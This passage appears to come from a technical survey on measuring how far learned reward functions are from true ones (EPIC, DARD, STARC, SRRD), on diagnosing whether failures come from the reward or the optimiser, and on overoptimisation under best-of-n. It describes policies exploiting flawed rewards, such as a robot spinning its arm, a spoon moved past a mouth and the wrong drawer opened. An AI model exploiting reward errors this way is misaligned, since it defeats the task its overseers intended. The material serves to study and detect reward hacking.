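| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the learned rewards, the distance predicted the outcome and depended little on the choice of coverage. For Mirage, the random moves rarely reached the false goal and the expert hardly ever did, so the worst reward in the table appeared to be one of the best. The mixture revealed the error because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random moves strayed from the path. Mirage has the same kind of error as d, and neither EPIC nor any other sampled test can find such an error unless it samples the states where the error occurs.

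EPIC also assumes that the task never ends, which can hide a real difference between two rewards. In an endless task, adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping. With γ = 0.9, setting Φ to −10 everywhere adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to every step. If runs can end, Φ must be 0 in the final state, so the same shaping adds 10 to the last step instead of 1. A learned reward that adds 1 to the true reward at every step lacks this larger final addition and may favour never finishing. But if the sample contains only steps before the end, EPIC gives it a distance of 0 from the true reward. Including the ended state as a separate state, with a reward of 0 under both functions, fixes this. The constant then stops at the end of the run, and EPIC can detect it.

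### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's averages pair states at random, so they include transitions that cannot happen. Including them lets EPIC cover changed environments and causes little trouble for a hand-written reward, but it is a problem for a learned one. If a household robot never teleports across the room in the training data, a neural network's score for teleporting is arbitrary, and EPIC mixes that score into the result.

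Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random pairings with states that a transition model predicts. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a possible next state from s, and S″ one from s′. The Pearson distance follows as before. Shaping still cancels, and all the transitions are possible except some in the last term, which jump from one neighbour of s to a neighbour of s′. These are at least short jumps.

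To confirm the problem with EPIC, Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that matched the true one, apart from shaping, on possible transitions and was random on impossible ones. In a simulated reaching task, a policy trained on this reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. The distance between the two rewards was 0 under DARD but 0.53 under EPIC. A reward model trained on impossible transitions as well as real ones had an EPIC distance of 0.03, compared with 0.18 for a model trained only on real transitions, even though the two models led to similar returns.

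DARD was also better at ordering rewards in the reaching task, where a policy trained on the true reward earned 82.4:

| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of the trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the worse reward as closer to the true one. DARD ranked the two correctly, but the difference of 0.014 was too small to suggest that one policy would earn less than half as much as the other. These distances are suitable for ranking rewards within one environment, but a threshold such as "below 0.1 is good" would have accepted both rewards.

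DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so it works only when their rewards clearly differ. When a robot's time steps are short and its reward changes smoothly, neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, and DARD mostly measures noise in the learned reward. Wulfe and colleagues saw this in the maze where EPIC had worked well. An inaccurate transition model can also cause errors, though in most of their tests a learned model gave nearly the same distances as the real one.

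### STARC and bounds on regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, asked what a distance would have to guarantee. They call a distance *sound* if a small value ensures small regret. More exactly, there must be a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (best J − worst J) × distance

The bracket is the range of true return that policies can achieve, so the bound limits the fraction of that range that a bad choice can lose. It covers any pair of policies, whereas EPIC's original bound covers only optimal ones. A distance is *complete* if, conversely, a large value guarantees that some choice favoured by the learned reward would lose a lot of true return.

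They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. A one-step example shows why. Suppose a coin toss changes both rewards by +100 or -100 whatever the policy does, while the true reward gives 1 extra for action A and the learned reward gives 1 extra for action B. The coin causes nearly all the variation in both rewards, so if both actions and both coin outcomes are weighted equally, the correlation is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward always chooses B, and loses all the true reward it could have influenced. EPIC's own bound still holds because it measures regret relative to the size of the rewards, which is about 100, so a loss of 1 is small.

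EPIC isn't complete either, since it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. DARD isn't complete in at least some environments, because impossible transitions can still affect it. It also has no proven upper bound on regret.

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and describes a family of distances. A practical version has three steps:

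1. Fix any policy, such as one that moves at random, and compute V(s), the average return from each state when following it.
2. Replace the reward for each action with its average over possible next states, adjusted for the values of the two states: E[r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].
3. Divide the results for each reward function by their overall size, for instance the square root of the sum of squares, and measure the distance between them.

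The second step computes each action's advantage over what the fixed policy would earn on average. This removes shaping and averages out luck. In the coin example, A and B have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 under the true reward, and −0.5 and 0.5 under the learned one. These are exact opposites, so the distance in step 3 is 2, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that it's 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and the constants depend on the environment, so the theorems don't give a formula for predicting regret from one measured distance.

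One experiment compared distances with the regret of optimal policies for 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the STARC version above. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.87. For EPIC, a poor choice of how to normalise and compare the rewards lowered the correlation to 0.05, so these details are worth reporting in any write-up.

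STARC provides these guarantees for only one environment. It averages over next states, which discards information that would matter if the transition probabilities changed, so a STARC distance of 0 in a simulator does not guarantee a distance of 0 for a robot that slips more often. EPIC keeps that information but can exaggerate or hide differences between rewards in the environment at hand. The better choice depends on where the experimenter intends to use the reward.

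Estimating a STARC distance from samples is also harder than computing it exactly. In a version of the reaching task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. This is the expected order, but the scale is badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues suggest this is because the method sums absolute values, so errors in either direction increase the total.

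### When the data contain few transitions

Recorded runs usually contain only a small part of the transitions that EPIC averages over. A grid of 10 by 10 squares has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make at most 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that the usual estimate of EPIC divides by the full number of transitions, including the missing ones. A missing transition then counts as a reward of 0, and the shaping no longer cancels.

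They demonstrated this on eight states, with 1,000 random shapings of a constant reward. When the sample included every transition, the canonical reward of one chosen step was always 0. Any variation across shapings is therefore error, and its standard deviation was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). Like DARD, it averages over states that follow the sampled ones, but it also averages over the whole sample. These averages leave some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four more average rewards to cancel it. The added terms use transitions, up to a few steps ahead, that are likely to be in the data. If the sample includes nearly all the transitions that lead forward from its states, SRRD's worst-case error from leftover shaping is half that of DARD and a third that of EPIC.

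In tests on a 20-by-20 grid and a task with moving obstacles, Nyanhongo and colleagues used sampled transitions to compare a reward with a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD approached 0 with the fewest transitions. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10%, and EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation without canonicalisation.

This shows that SRRD is good at recognising equivalent rewards, but a distance must also tell different rewards apart. The paper also uses the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, across 28 combinations of tasks and reward types. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. The paper leaves out STARC because calculating its values adds a computationally demanding step, so it's unclear whether SRRD or STARC works better on sparse data.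 These tests also don't measure how well SRRD predicts regret.

### Comparing returns

A simpler option is to compute the true and learned return of each recorded run and correlate the two. This needs no transition model and avoids impossible transitions. The method fails when runs start in different states, because shaping subtracts Φ of the starting state from each discounted return. In one simple task with random starts, two equivalent rewards had a return-based distance of 0.56. Gleave and colleagues show that suitable shaping can push this distance arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, whatever the underlying rewards are.

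The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses only the order of the returns. Muslimani and colleagues designed it to compare a reward with human preferences, so it also works when nobody knows the true reward. Over a set of pairs, it is

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order under both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite order. X counts pairs tied only under the reward being tested, and Y counts those tied only under the reference. With 8 agreements, 1 disagreement and 1 pair tied only under the reward being tested, the coefficient is 7/√90, or about 0.74. Without ties, the coefficient is ranking accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It is 0 for the four-output example, because the learned reward orders a, b and c correctly but places d wrongly against all three.

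Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, shaping is certain to preserve the order of all sets of runs only if the runs have the same distribution of starting states. The simplest precaution is to compare runs that begin in the same state.

### A procedure for each test bed

For a one-step task, an evaluator can compute the Pearson distance twice, once weighting outputs by the starting policy and once weighting them equally. Before each calculation, the evaluator subtracts each prompt's average from its scores, using the same weights as in the correlation. If the two results disagree, the error is probably on rare outputs. The evaluator can then sort the outputs by learned reward and write the true reward next to each. In the four-output example, the error on d appears in the first line of this list. For text, there are too many possible outputs to list, but the same check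 works on a large sample for each prompt.

For a gridworld, a good measure is a STARC distance, computed exactly and with the ended state included. If the map or the chance of slipping might change later, EPIC is a useful addition, with equal weights on all the moves that could become possible. Heat maps of both rewards help too, but only after canonicalising the rewards, because equivalent rewards can look completely different on the raw maps. Another useful check is to add up the learned rewards around a few short loops. Without discounting, shaping leaves these totals unchanged, so a positive total where the true one is negative is a real error, and a policy trained on the learned reward may never finish.

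A simulated robot requires estimates, so start by testing the measure itself:

1. Sample transitions from random moves, from a competent policy and from mixtures of the two. Once there is a policy trained on the learned reward, add its runs as well.
2. Measure the distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of itself and to its own negative. The first should be close to 0 and the second close to the maximum. If the copy comes out at 0.9, as in the reaching task, a learned reward at 0.9 may be perfect.
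3. Use DARD if a reliable transition model is available and neighbouring transitions differ clearly in reward. With short time steps and a smooth reward, use EPIC and a sampled STARC distance instead, and check whether they rank the candidate rewards in the same order.
4. If there are only recorded runs and no simulator to fill the gaps, use SRRD.

In a plot of learned return against true return for runs from one starting state, points far above the general trend are runs that the learned reward overrates. Plotting both rewards over time for one of these runs usually narrows the error down to a few seconds of video, which someone can watch.

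## Training a policy on the recovered reward and locating the failure

The distance between the true and learned rewards is not enough to predict what a training algorithm, or optimiser, will do with the learned one. The optimiser makes errors of its own, and Gleave and colleagues point out that an experimenter can't tell from a trained policy's behaviour alone whether the reward was wrong or the optimiser was weak. When the true reward is known, a few extra measurements can distinguish these two causes.

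### Splitting the regret

Let π° be a policy that perfectly maximises the learned reward. The regret of the trained policy π̂ then splits into two parts:

regret = [J(π\*) − J(π°)] + [J(π°) − J(π̂)]

J is the average return under the true reward throughout. The first bracket is the true return lost by optimising the learned reward perfectly, so it measures the harm in the learned reward itself and can't be negative. The second bracket compares π°, the policy that perfect optimisation would produce, with the policy actually trained. It is negative whenever the trained policy does worse than π° on the learned reward but better on the true reward.

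In the four-output example, π° always produces d, so the reward's part of the regret is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. Suppose training ends with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.05 for a, b, c and d. This policy earns 0.78, so the optimiser's part is −0.78 and the regret is only 0.12. The regret is low because the optimiser has not fully maximised the recovered reward. This can easily happen when the overrated output is rare. A hundred samples from the starting policy miss d 37% of the time, and d's high score cannot affect training if d is never sampled.

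In a gridworld, an exact solver gives the best possible return under each reward, and the experimenter can score the trained policy on both. For the policy above, the four numbers are:

| | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible return | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Trained policy's return | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The difference in the true-reward column is the regret. The difference in the learned-reward column, 0.17, is how much learned return the optimiser could still gain. Because learned rewards have an arbitrary scale, it helps to divide this gap by the difference between the best policy's learned return and a random policy's.

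To see where further training would lead, the experimenter also has to score π° on the true reward, because the four numbers do not show this. Here, π° scores 0. If several policies tie for the best learned return, their true returns can differ, so the highest and lowest are both worth reporting.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) offers an indicator of optimisation error that is easier to compute, the size of the gradient at the end of training. But this only bounds the distance to a point where training would settle, which may not be the best policy. For example, a policy that puts nearly all its probability on c has almost no gradient, even though d scores higher.

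### When nobody can compute the best policy

For simulated robots, π° is unknown, so Tien and colleagues (2022) used a substitute. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both on the learned reward. If the policy trained on the learned reward scores higher but does worse at the task, the learned reward is wrong. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher, the optimiser has missed a policy it should have found.

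In HalfCheetah, the running robot, the answer changed with the number of comparisons. Each cell gives the return of the policy trained on the learned reward, then that of the policy trained on the true one:

| Comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Scored on the learned reward | Scored on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 and 1,101 | 1,627 and 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 and 676 | 2,968 and 3,447 |
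| 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 and 816 | 1,237 and 3,447 |

With 780 comparisons, the learned reward preferred the worse policy, so the reward was wrong. With 52,326, it strongly preferred the better policy, and the optimiser had failed to find it. Someone who looked only at true returns would have concluded that the largest data set produced the worst reward. (The learned returns are comparable within a row but not between rows.)

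This test can show that a reward is faulty, but it can't rule out faults. In the last row, a stronger optimiser might find the policy that earns 816, or it might find a third policy that scores even higher but runs badly.

Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, equal to a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The policy that maximizes the recovered reward r̂ minus this penalty gives each output its starting probability times e^(r̂/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 0.2 in the four-output example, the probability of c rises from 0.19 to 0.72, that of d from 0.01 to 0.06, and the average true reward from 0.42 to 0.74. Training on the true reward with the same penalty would ideally raise that average to 0.79, so the error on d lowers it by 0.05.

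In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) turn this formula into an estimate. They sample responses from the starting model and reweight them to predict the ideal policy's return under any reward, without any training. On a safety task and a summarisation task, direct preference optimisation and two widely used policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below this limit, while best-of-n came close. Weak optimisation is therefore a realistic explanation for disappointing results with language models too. However, the estimate can only reweight responses that appear in the sample, so a small sample would often miss an output like d.

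### Why a small average error gives little protection

Suppose an experimenter measures how far the learned reward is from the true one on the comparison data and finds a tiny average error. How much regret can remain? For a one-step task, the regret can also be written as

[J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

where Ĵ is the average return under the learned reward. From left to right, the brackets are how much the learned reward underrates the best policy, how much higher it scores the best policy than the trained one, and how much it overrates the trained policy. If π̂ maximises the learned reward, the middle bracket is at most 0.

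Each outer bracket averages the reward errors, weighted by how often the policy in question produces each output. Let ε be the average absolute error in the data, and let C(π) be the largest ratio between how often π produces an output and how often that output appears in the data. The errors that π meets then average at most C(π) × ε, which gives

regret ≤ ε × (C(π\*) + C(π̂))

If π̂ does not fully maximise the learned reward, its shortfall, Ĵ(π°) − Ĵ(π̂), is added to the right-hand side. In a gridworld, the same argument applies to how often a policy makes each transition, with the result divided by 1 − γ. (Comparisons leave a constant undetermined, so ε should be measured after choosing the constant that makes it smallest.)

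In the four-output example, with data drawn from the starting policy, the error on d is 1 and d makes up 1% of the data, so ε is 0.01. The best policy always produces c, and its ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The policy that maximises the learned reward always produces d, and its ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. The bound is 0.01 × (5.3 + 100), or about 1.05, and the actual loss is 0.9.

An error of 0.01 on every output would give the same ε, but a policy that maximises such a reward could lose at most 0.02. The average does not distinguish the two cases, and training moves the policy towards overrated outputs. Labelling more pairs from the starting policy does not change the ratio of 100. If the four outputs were equally common in the data, the ratio would be 4 and ε would be 0.25, so the error would be easy to notice.

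Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a similar bound using squared errors. They also analyse a pessimistic rule, which subtracts a penalty from the score of poorly covered outputs. In the example, the penalty is

0.0995 × √(1/probability − 1)

where 0.0995 is the typical size of the error, measured as a standard deviation. This lowers the score of c from 0.9 to 0.69 and that of d from 1.0 to 0.01, so the rule picks c. The guarantee for this rule depends on how well the data cover the best policy but not on how well they cover the others. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* explains why this matters. Without pessimism (2024), the data have to cover every policy that training might choose. The difficulty is that the rule needs to know the typical error, which nobody can measure without a true reward.

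Pessimism doesn't help if the best output is itself rare in the data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider methods that can sample from the starting policy and look up learned rewards. For any such method, they prove that some combination of true and learned reward leads to a regret of at least

¼ × √(coverage ratio × mean squared error)

With a ratio of 100 and a mean squared error of 0.01, the loss is 0.25. Better use of the same learned reward can't remove it, so the experimenter needs more accurate labels or data from other behaviour.

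### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

In the usual test loop, the learned reward and the policy change together. New comparisons correct the reward whenever the policy starts to exploit it, so the final policy has learned from a series of rewards, of which only the last remains. Relearning tests whether that last reward is enough on its own to train a good policy. The experimenter freezes it, trains a new, randomly initialized policy on it, and scores that policy on the true reward.

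Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They found that the policy persistently exploited the learned reward only when they froze that reward. McKinney and colleagues focused their 2023 experiments on relearning.

In HalfCheetah, they kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for totals from 1 to 8 million steps. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, giving 50 relearning runs per setting. With longer training, the original policies earned more true reward and the new ones earned less. An experimenter who checked only the original policies would have picked the setting whose learned rewards produced the worst new policies.

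The data sets may explain this. At 1 million steps, the compared segments ranged from poor to good running, but at 8 million, nearly all of them came from good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learned to tell good segments from slightly better ones, but learned little about which behaviour improves on random movement, where a new policy has to start. Christiano and colleagues had the opposite problem when they collected all labels at the start, because their data lacked late behaviour.

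A relearning failure therefore has two possible explanations. The frozen reward may score some bad behaviour above the original policy's, or it may score the original policy highest but give an untrained policy no usable guidance. Scoring the original and relearned policies on the frozen reward shows which explanation applies. If the relearned policy scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the original scores higher, the optimiser failed to find the higher-scoring behaviour, although the reward may have caused this by being nearly flat or misleading at the start of training.

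In the same study's two-room gridworld, the researchers solved for the new policy directly instead of training it, so its failures clearly come from a wrong reward. The map is 20 by 20 squares, and a wall with a two-square gap separates an inside room, where the reward is, from an outside room. They used 2,500 comparisons and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The original policies spent most of their time inside, so the data contained little information about the outside room, and single reward networks sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any inside. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

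When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the benefit appeared only in relearning. If the five networks make independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is about 45% as large (1/√5), and an isolated peak in one network is much less likely to exceed the real rewards after averaging.

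Using five networks does not reduce the errors they all share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models for language models but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one trained on the true reward if the members' errors average out, but not if the members share them.

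In a smaller 10-by-10 gridworld, longer training did not make new policies worse, although the EPIC distance to the true reward started to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a policy in such a small world either finds the best behaviour every time or explores too little to learn anything, so performance does not decline gradually.

Later experiments found that training a new policy on the recovered reward often works. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new policies for a simulated walker usually did slightly worse than the originals. Those for a four-legged robot sometimes did better, depending on the reward model and the number of labels.

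*EvIL* (2024) studied rewards recovered from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Plain retraining on the recovered reward gave a negative return on the four-legged Ant robot and stalled at mediocre performance on three others. Using several reward models and periodically resetting the policy during reward learning improved the results considerably, and adding a potential-shaping term improved them further. Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so this last improvement suggests that part of the problem was the optimiser.

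*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) pretrained a reward model on observed rewards, not comparisons, then froze it and continued training the policy on it. The policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including HalfCheetah, where the pretraining data came entirely from random exploration. It failed where the pretraining data had not captured the true reward.

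### Rewards that learn the wrong cause

Poor coverage also explains the failures that Tien and colleagues found in assistive robots, where a learned reward can be accurate on held-out pairs and still encourage a robot to move a spoon behind a person's head. They repeated the experiments with three amounts of data:

| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward |
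| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | −5.6 |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | |
| | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | |
| Feeding a person | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 128.9 |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | |
| Scratching an itch | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 248.4 |
| | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | |
| | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | |
| Lunar Lander | 780 | 92.1% | −5,496 | 178.6 |
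| | 7,140 | 93.7% | −6,272 | |
| | 52,326 | 94.3% | −747 | |

Accuracy rose with every increase in data, but true returns rose steadily only in the feeding task. In all twelve cases, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so the learned reward caused the failure each time. The returns are averages over three runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

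The larger data sets also added less variety than their number of comparisons suggests. Tien and colleagues compared every possible pair from 40, 120 or 324 recorded runs, so the largest set had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many runs. All the runs came from one expert policy with varying amounts of random movement. More pairs from such runs make the ranking of familiar behaviour more precise, but add little about behaviour that neither the expert nor its noisy versions show.

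In the reaching task, the trained robot folds its arm and spins. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, but in the recorded runs, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly mattered on those runs because speeds were moderate. The trained policy spun much faster, so the speed term outweighed everything else despite its small weight. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, improved the policy greatly.

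To find such errors, Tien and colleagues computed how the learned reward changes with each input at each time step of a run. In the feeding task, the learned reward rose as the spoon approached the mouth, as it should, but kept rising after the spoon had passed, when a correct reward would fall.

Measuring the distance between the learned and true rewards on both the comparison data and the trained policies' behaviour also helps locate the failure. On the comparison data from one version of the feeding task, a reward fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one fitted to error-free labels (an EPIC distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the policies' behaviour (0.164 against 0.130). Similarly, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the comparison data (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the policies' behaviour (0.707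 against 0.598).

By contrast, the error from a missing input was visible before policy training. When the reward model did not receive the food's location, the distance was 0.684 on the comparison data and 0.699 on the policy's behaviour. The robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. A policy with the same restricted input succeeded in 99% of attempts when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed the missing information.

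The failure on itch scratching was harder to fix. More data, larger networks and cleaner inputs did not produce a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just made a scratching motion. The model's original inputs already included the information that defines this motion, but the model did not learn to combine it.

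Collecting new comparisons from the current policy, the natural remedy for poor coverage, did not work in these tasks either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added ten new runs and updated both the reward and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though accuracy stayed high. The researchers also penalised the policy for leaving the training data, using a classifier that distinguishes the data from the policy's behaviour. This made the results worse, apparently because the policy exploited the classifier's errors as well.

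### When success and one kind of failure rise together

In all these cases, the true return was low enough to raise suspicion. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, describe a failure that a rising true return conceals. They fine-tuned a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images of a run against a written instruction. Sometimes the arm opened the upper drawer instead, which they call a wrong-object failure.

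The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point change has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so training on the true signal may not have affected wrong-object failures. Both conditions used the same starting policy and optimiser, so the learned reward caused the increase. Policies trained in simulation showed the same pattern on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures were 8.3% before training, 24.2% with Robometer and 10.0% with the completion signal.

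Regret does not reveal this problem because the completion signal gives the same score to a run that opens the wrong drawer and a run that barely moves. Replacing the second kind of failure with the first therefore leaves the true reward unchanged. The experimenter has to count each kind of failure separately.

Robometer's overall accuracy also hides the problem. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. For wrong-object failures, which are about 17% of all failures, that rate is 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure is high because the other failures are far more common, and for those the rate is about 91%.

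The reweighting formula for the ideal policy explains why successes and wrong-object failures both become more common. Under a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy, an outcome's probability rises if its average learned reward is above the average for all runs. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs. Training therefore shifted probability from the low-scoring failures to both successes and wrong-object failures, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

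Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs no training. They run the starting policy, label each outcome, and compare the average learned reward of wrong-object failures with that of the runs those failures would replace. On a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, the share of runs that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell to 0. The check was right in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions came before training. It took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training one policy. It requires someone to think of the relevant kind of failure beforehand.

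The researchers based a repair on the same explanation. After each simulated run, they put every object that the instruction does not mention back in its original place, rendered the images again, and scored them with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the true signal.

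### From symptom to next check

Before attributing a policy's failure to the learned reward, an experimenter should train a policy on the true reward with the same settings. The table applies when the true reward is available for all the checks.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A policy trained on the true reward also fails | The optimiser or its settings | Fix the training before testing any learned reward |
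| The learned reward scores the trained policy below one trained on the true reward | Weak optimiser | Train longer or differently, then score again, because the reward may also be wrong |
| The learned reward scores the trained policy higher, but its true return is lower | Wrong reward | Sort runs by learned reward and look at the top ones |
| The trained policy does well, but an exact maximiser of the learned reward does badly | A weak optimiser is hiding a wrong reward | Find the states or outputs that only the maximiser uses |
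| A new policy does worse than the original, and the frozen reward scores the new one higher | Spurious high rewards outside the data | Compare ensemble members there and collect comparisons |
| A new policy does worse than the original, and the frozen reward scores the original higher | Too little guidance for a beginner | Add comparisons of poor and middling behaviour, or a shaping term |
| The reward distance is small on the comparison data and large on the policy's behaviour | Poor coverage or a wrong cause | See how the learned reward changes with each input |
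| The reward distance is large on both | A missing input, or one too complex to learn | List what the true reward depends on and what the model can see |
| Success and one kind of failure both rise | The learned reward scores that failure above the runs it replaces | Average the learned reward by type of outcome on the starting policy |

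## What happens as the policy is optimised harder

In the four-output example, a partly trained policy earned a true reward of 0.78, but a policy that fully maximises the learned reward earns 0. The same learned reward can therefore help or harm, depending on how much the policy is optimised for it. This is easiest to see with best-of-n, because n alone sets the amount of optimisation and no training is needed.

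### Best-of-n on the four outputs

To calculate what best-of-n produces, sort the outputs by learned reward and let Fᵢ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than output i. For a, b, c and d, F is 0.5, 0.8, 0.99 and 1. The best of n draws scores no higher than output i only if every draw does, which has probability Fᵢⁿ. The chance that best-of-n returns exactly output i is therefore

Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ, with F₀ = 0

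Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the same formula to a five-output example. With n = 4, the chance of c is 0.99⁴ − 0.8⁴ = 0.96 − 0.41 = 0.55. Multiplying each output's chance by its reward and adding up gives the averages:

| n | Chance of c | Chance of d | Learned reward | True reward | Distance from start | Bound on distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
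| 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.431 | 0.421 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.721 | 0.682 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.876 | 0.771 | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.947 | 0.473 | 2.37 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.992 | 0.069 | 4.11 | 4.55 |

The learned reward keeps rising as n grows, while the true reward peaks at n = 11. An extra draw helps if it produces c when the earlier draws missed it, and hurts if it produces d. After 11 draws, there is a 91% chance that c or d has already turned up, so there is little left to gain, but each further draw still adds almost a percentage point to the chance of d. From n = 76 onwards, the true reward is lower than for a single output taken at random.

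Making the error ten times as rare only about doubles the number of draws at which the true reward peaks. If d had a starting probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, with the difference going to c, the true reward would peak at 0.878 when n = 21.

The distance in the table is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n it is never more than

ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this bound alongside similar ones for other measures of distance. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows cases where the true distance levels off below the bound, though many experimenters use the formula as if it were exact. Here the distance can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.61, because that is the distance of a policy that always produces d. The bound keeps growing, by about 2.3 for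 each tenfold increase in draws.

### Noise, rare errors and constant offsets

Suppose that the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. An output with a high score is then partly good and partly lucky. Measured from the average output, the expected gain is

true gain = learned gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, on average half of any gain in the learned reward is also a gain in the true reward. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. If the learned reward is used to pick the best of 10 outputs, that output is on average 2.18 above the mean on the learned reward and 1.09 above it on the true reward. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Selecting on the true reward would have gained 1.54 with 10 outputs and 3.24 with 1,000. Noise of this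 kind reduces the gain from selection, but more selection never makes the result worse.

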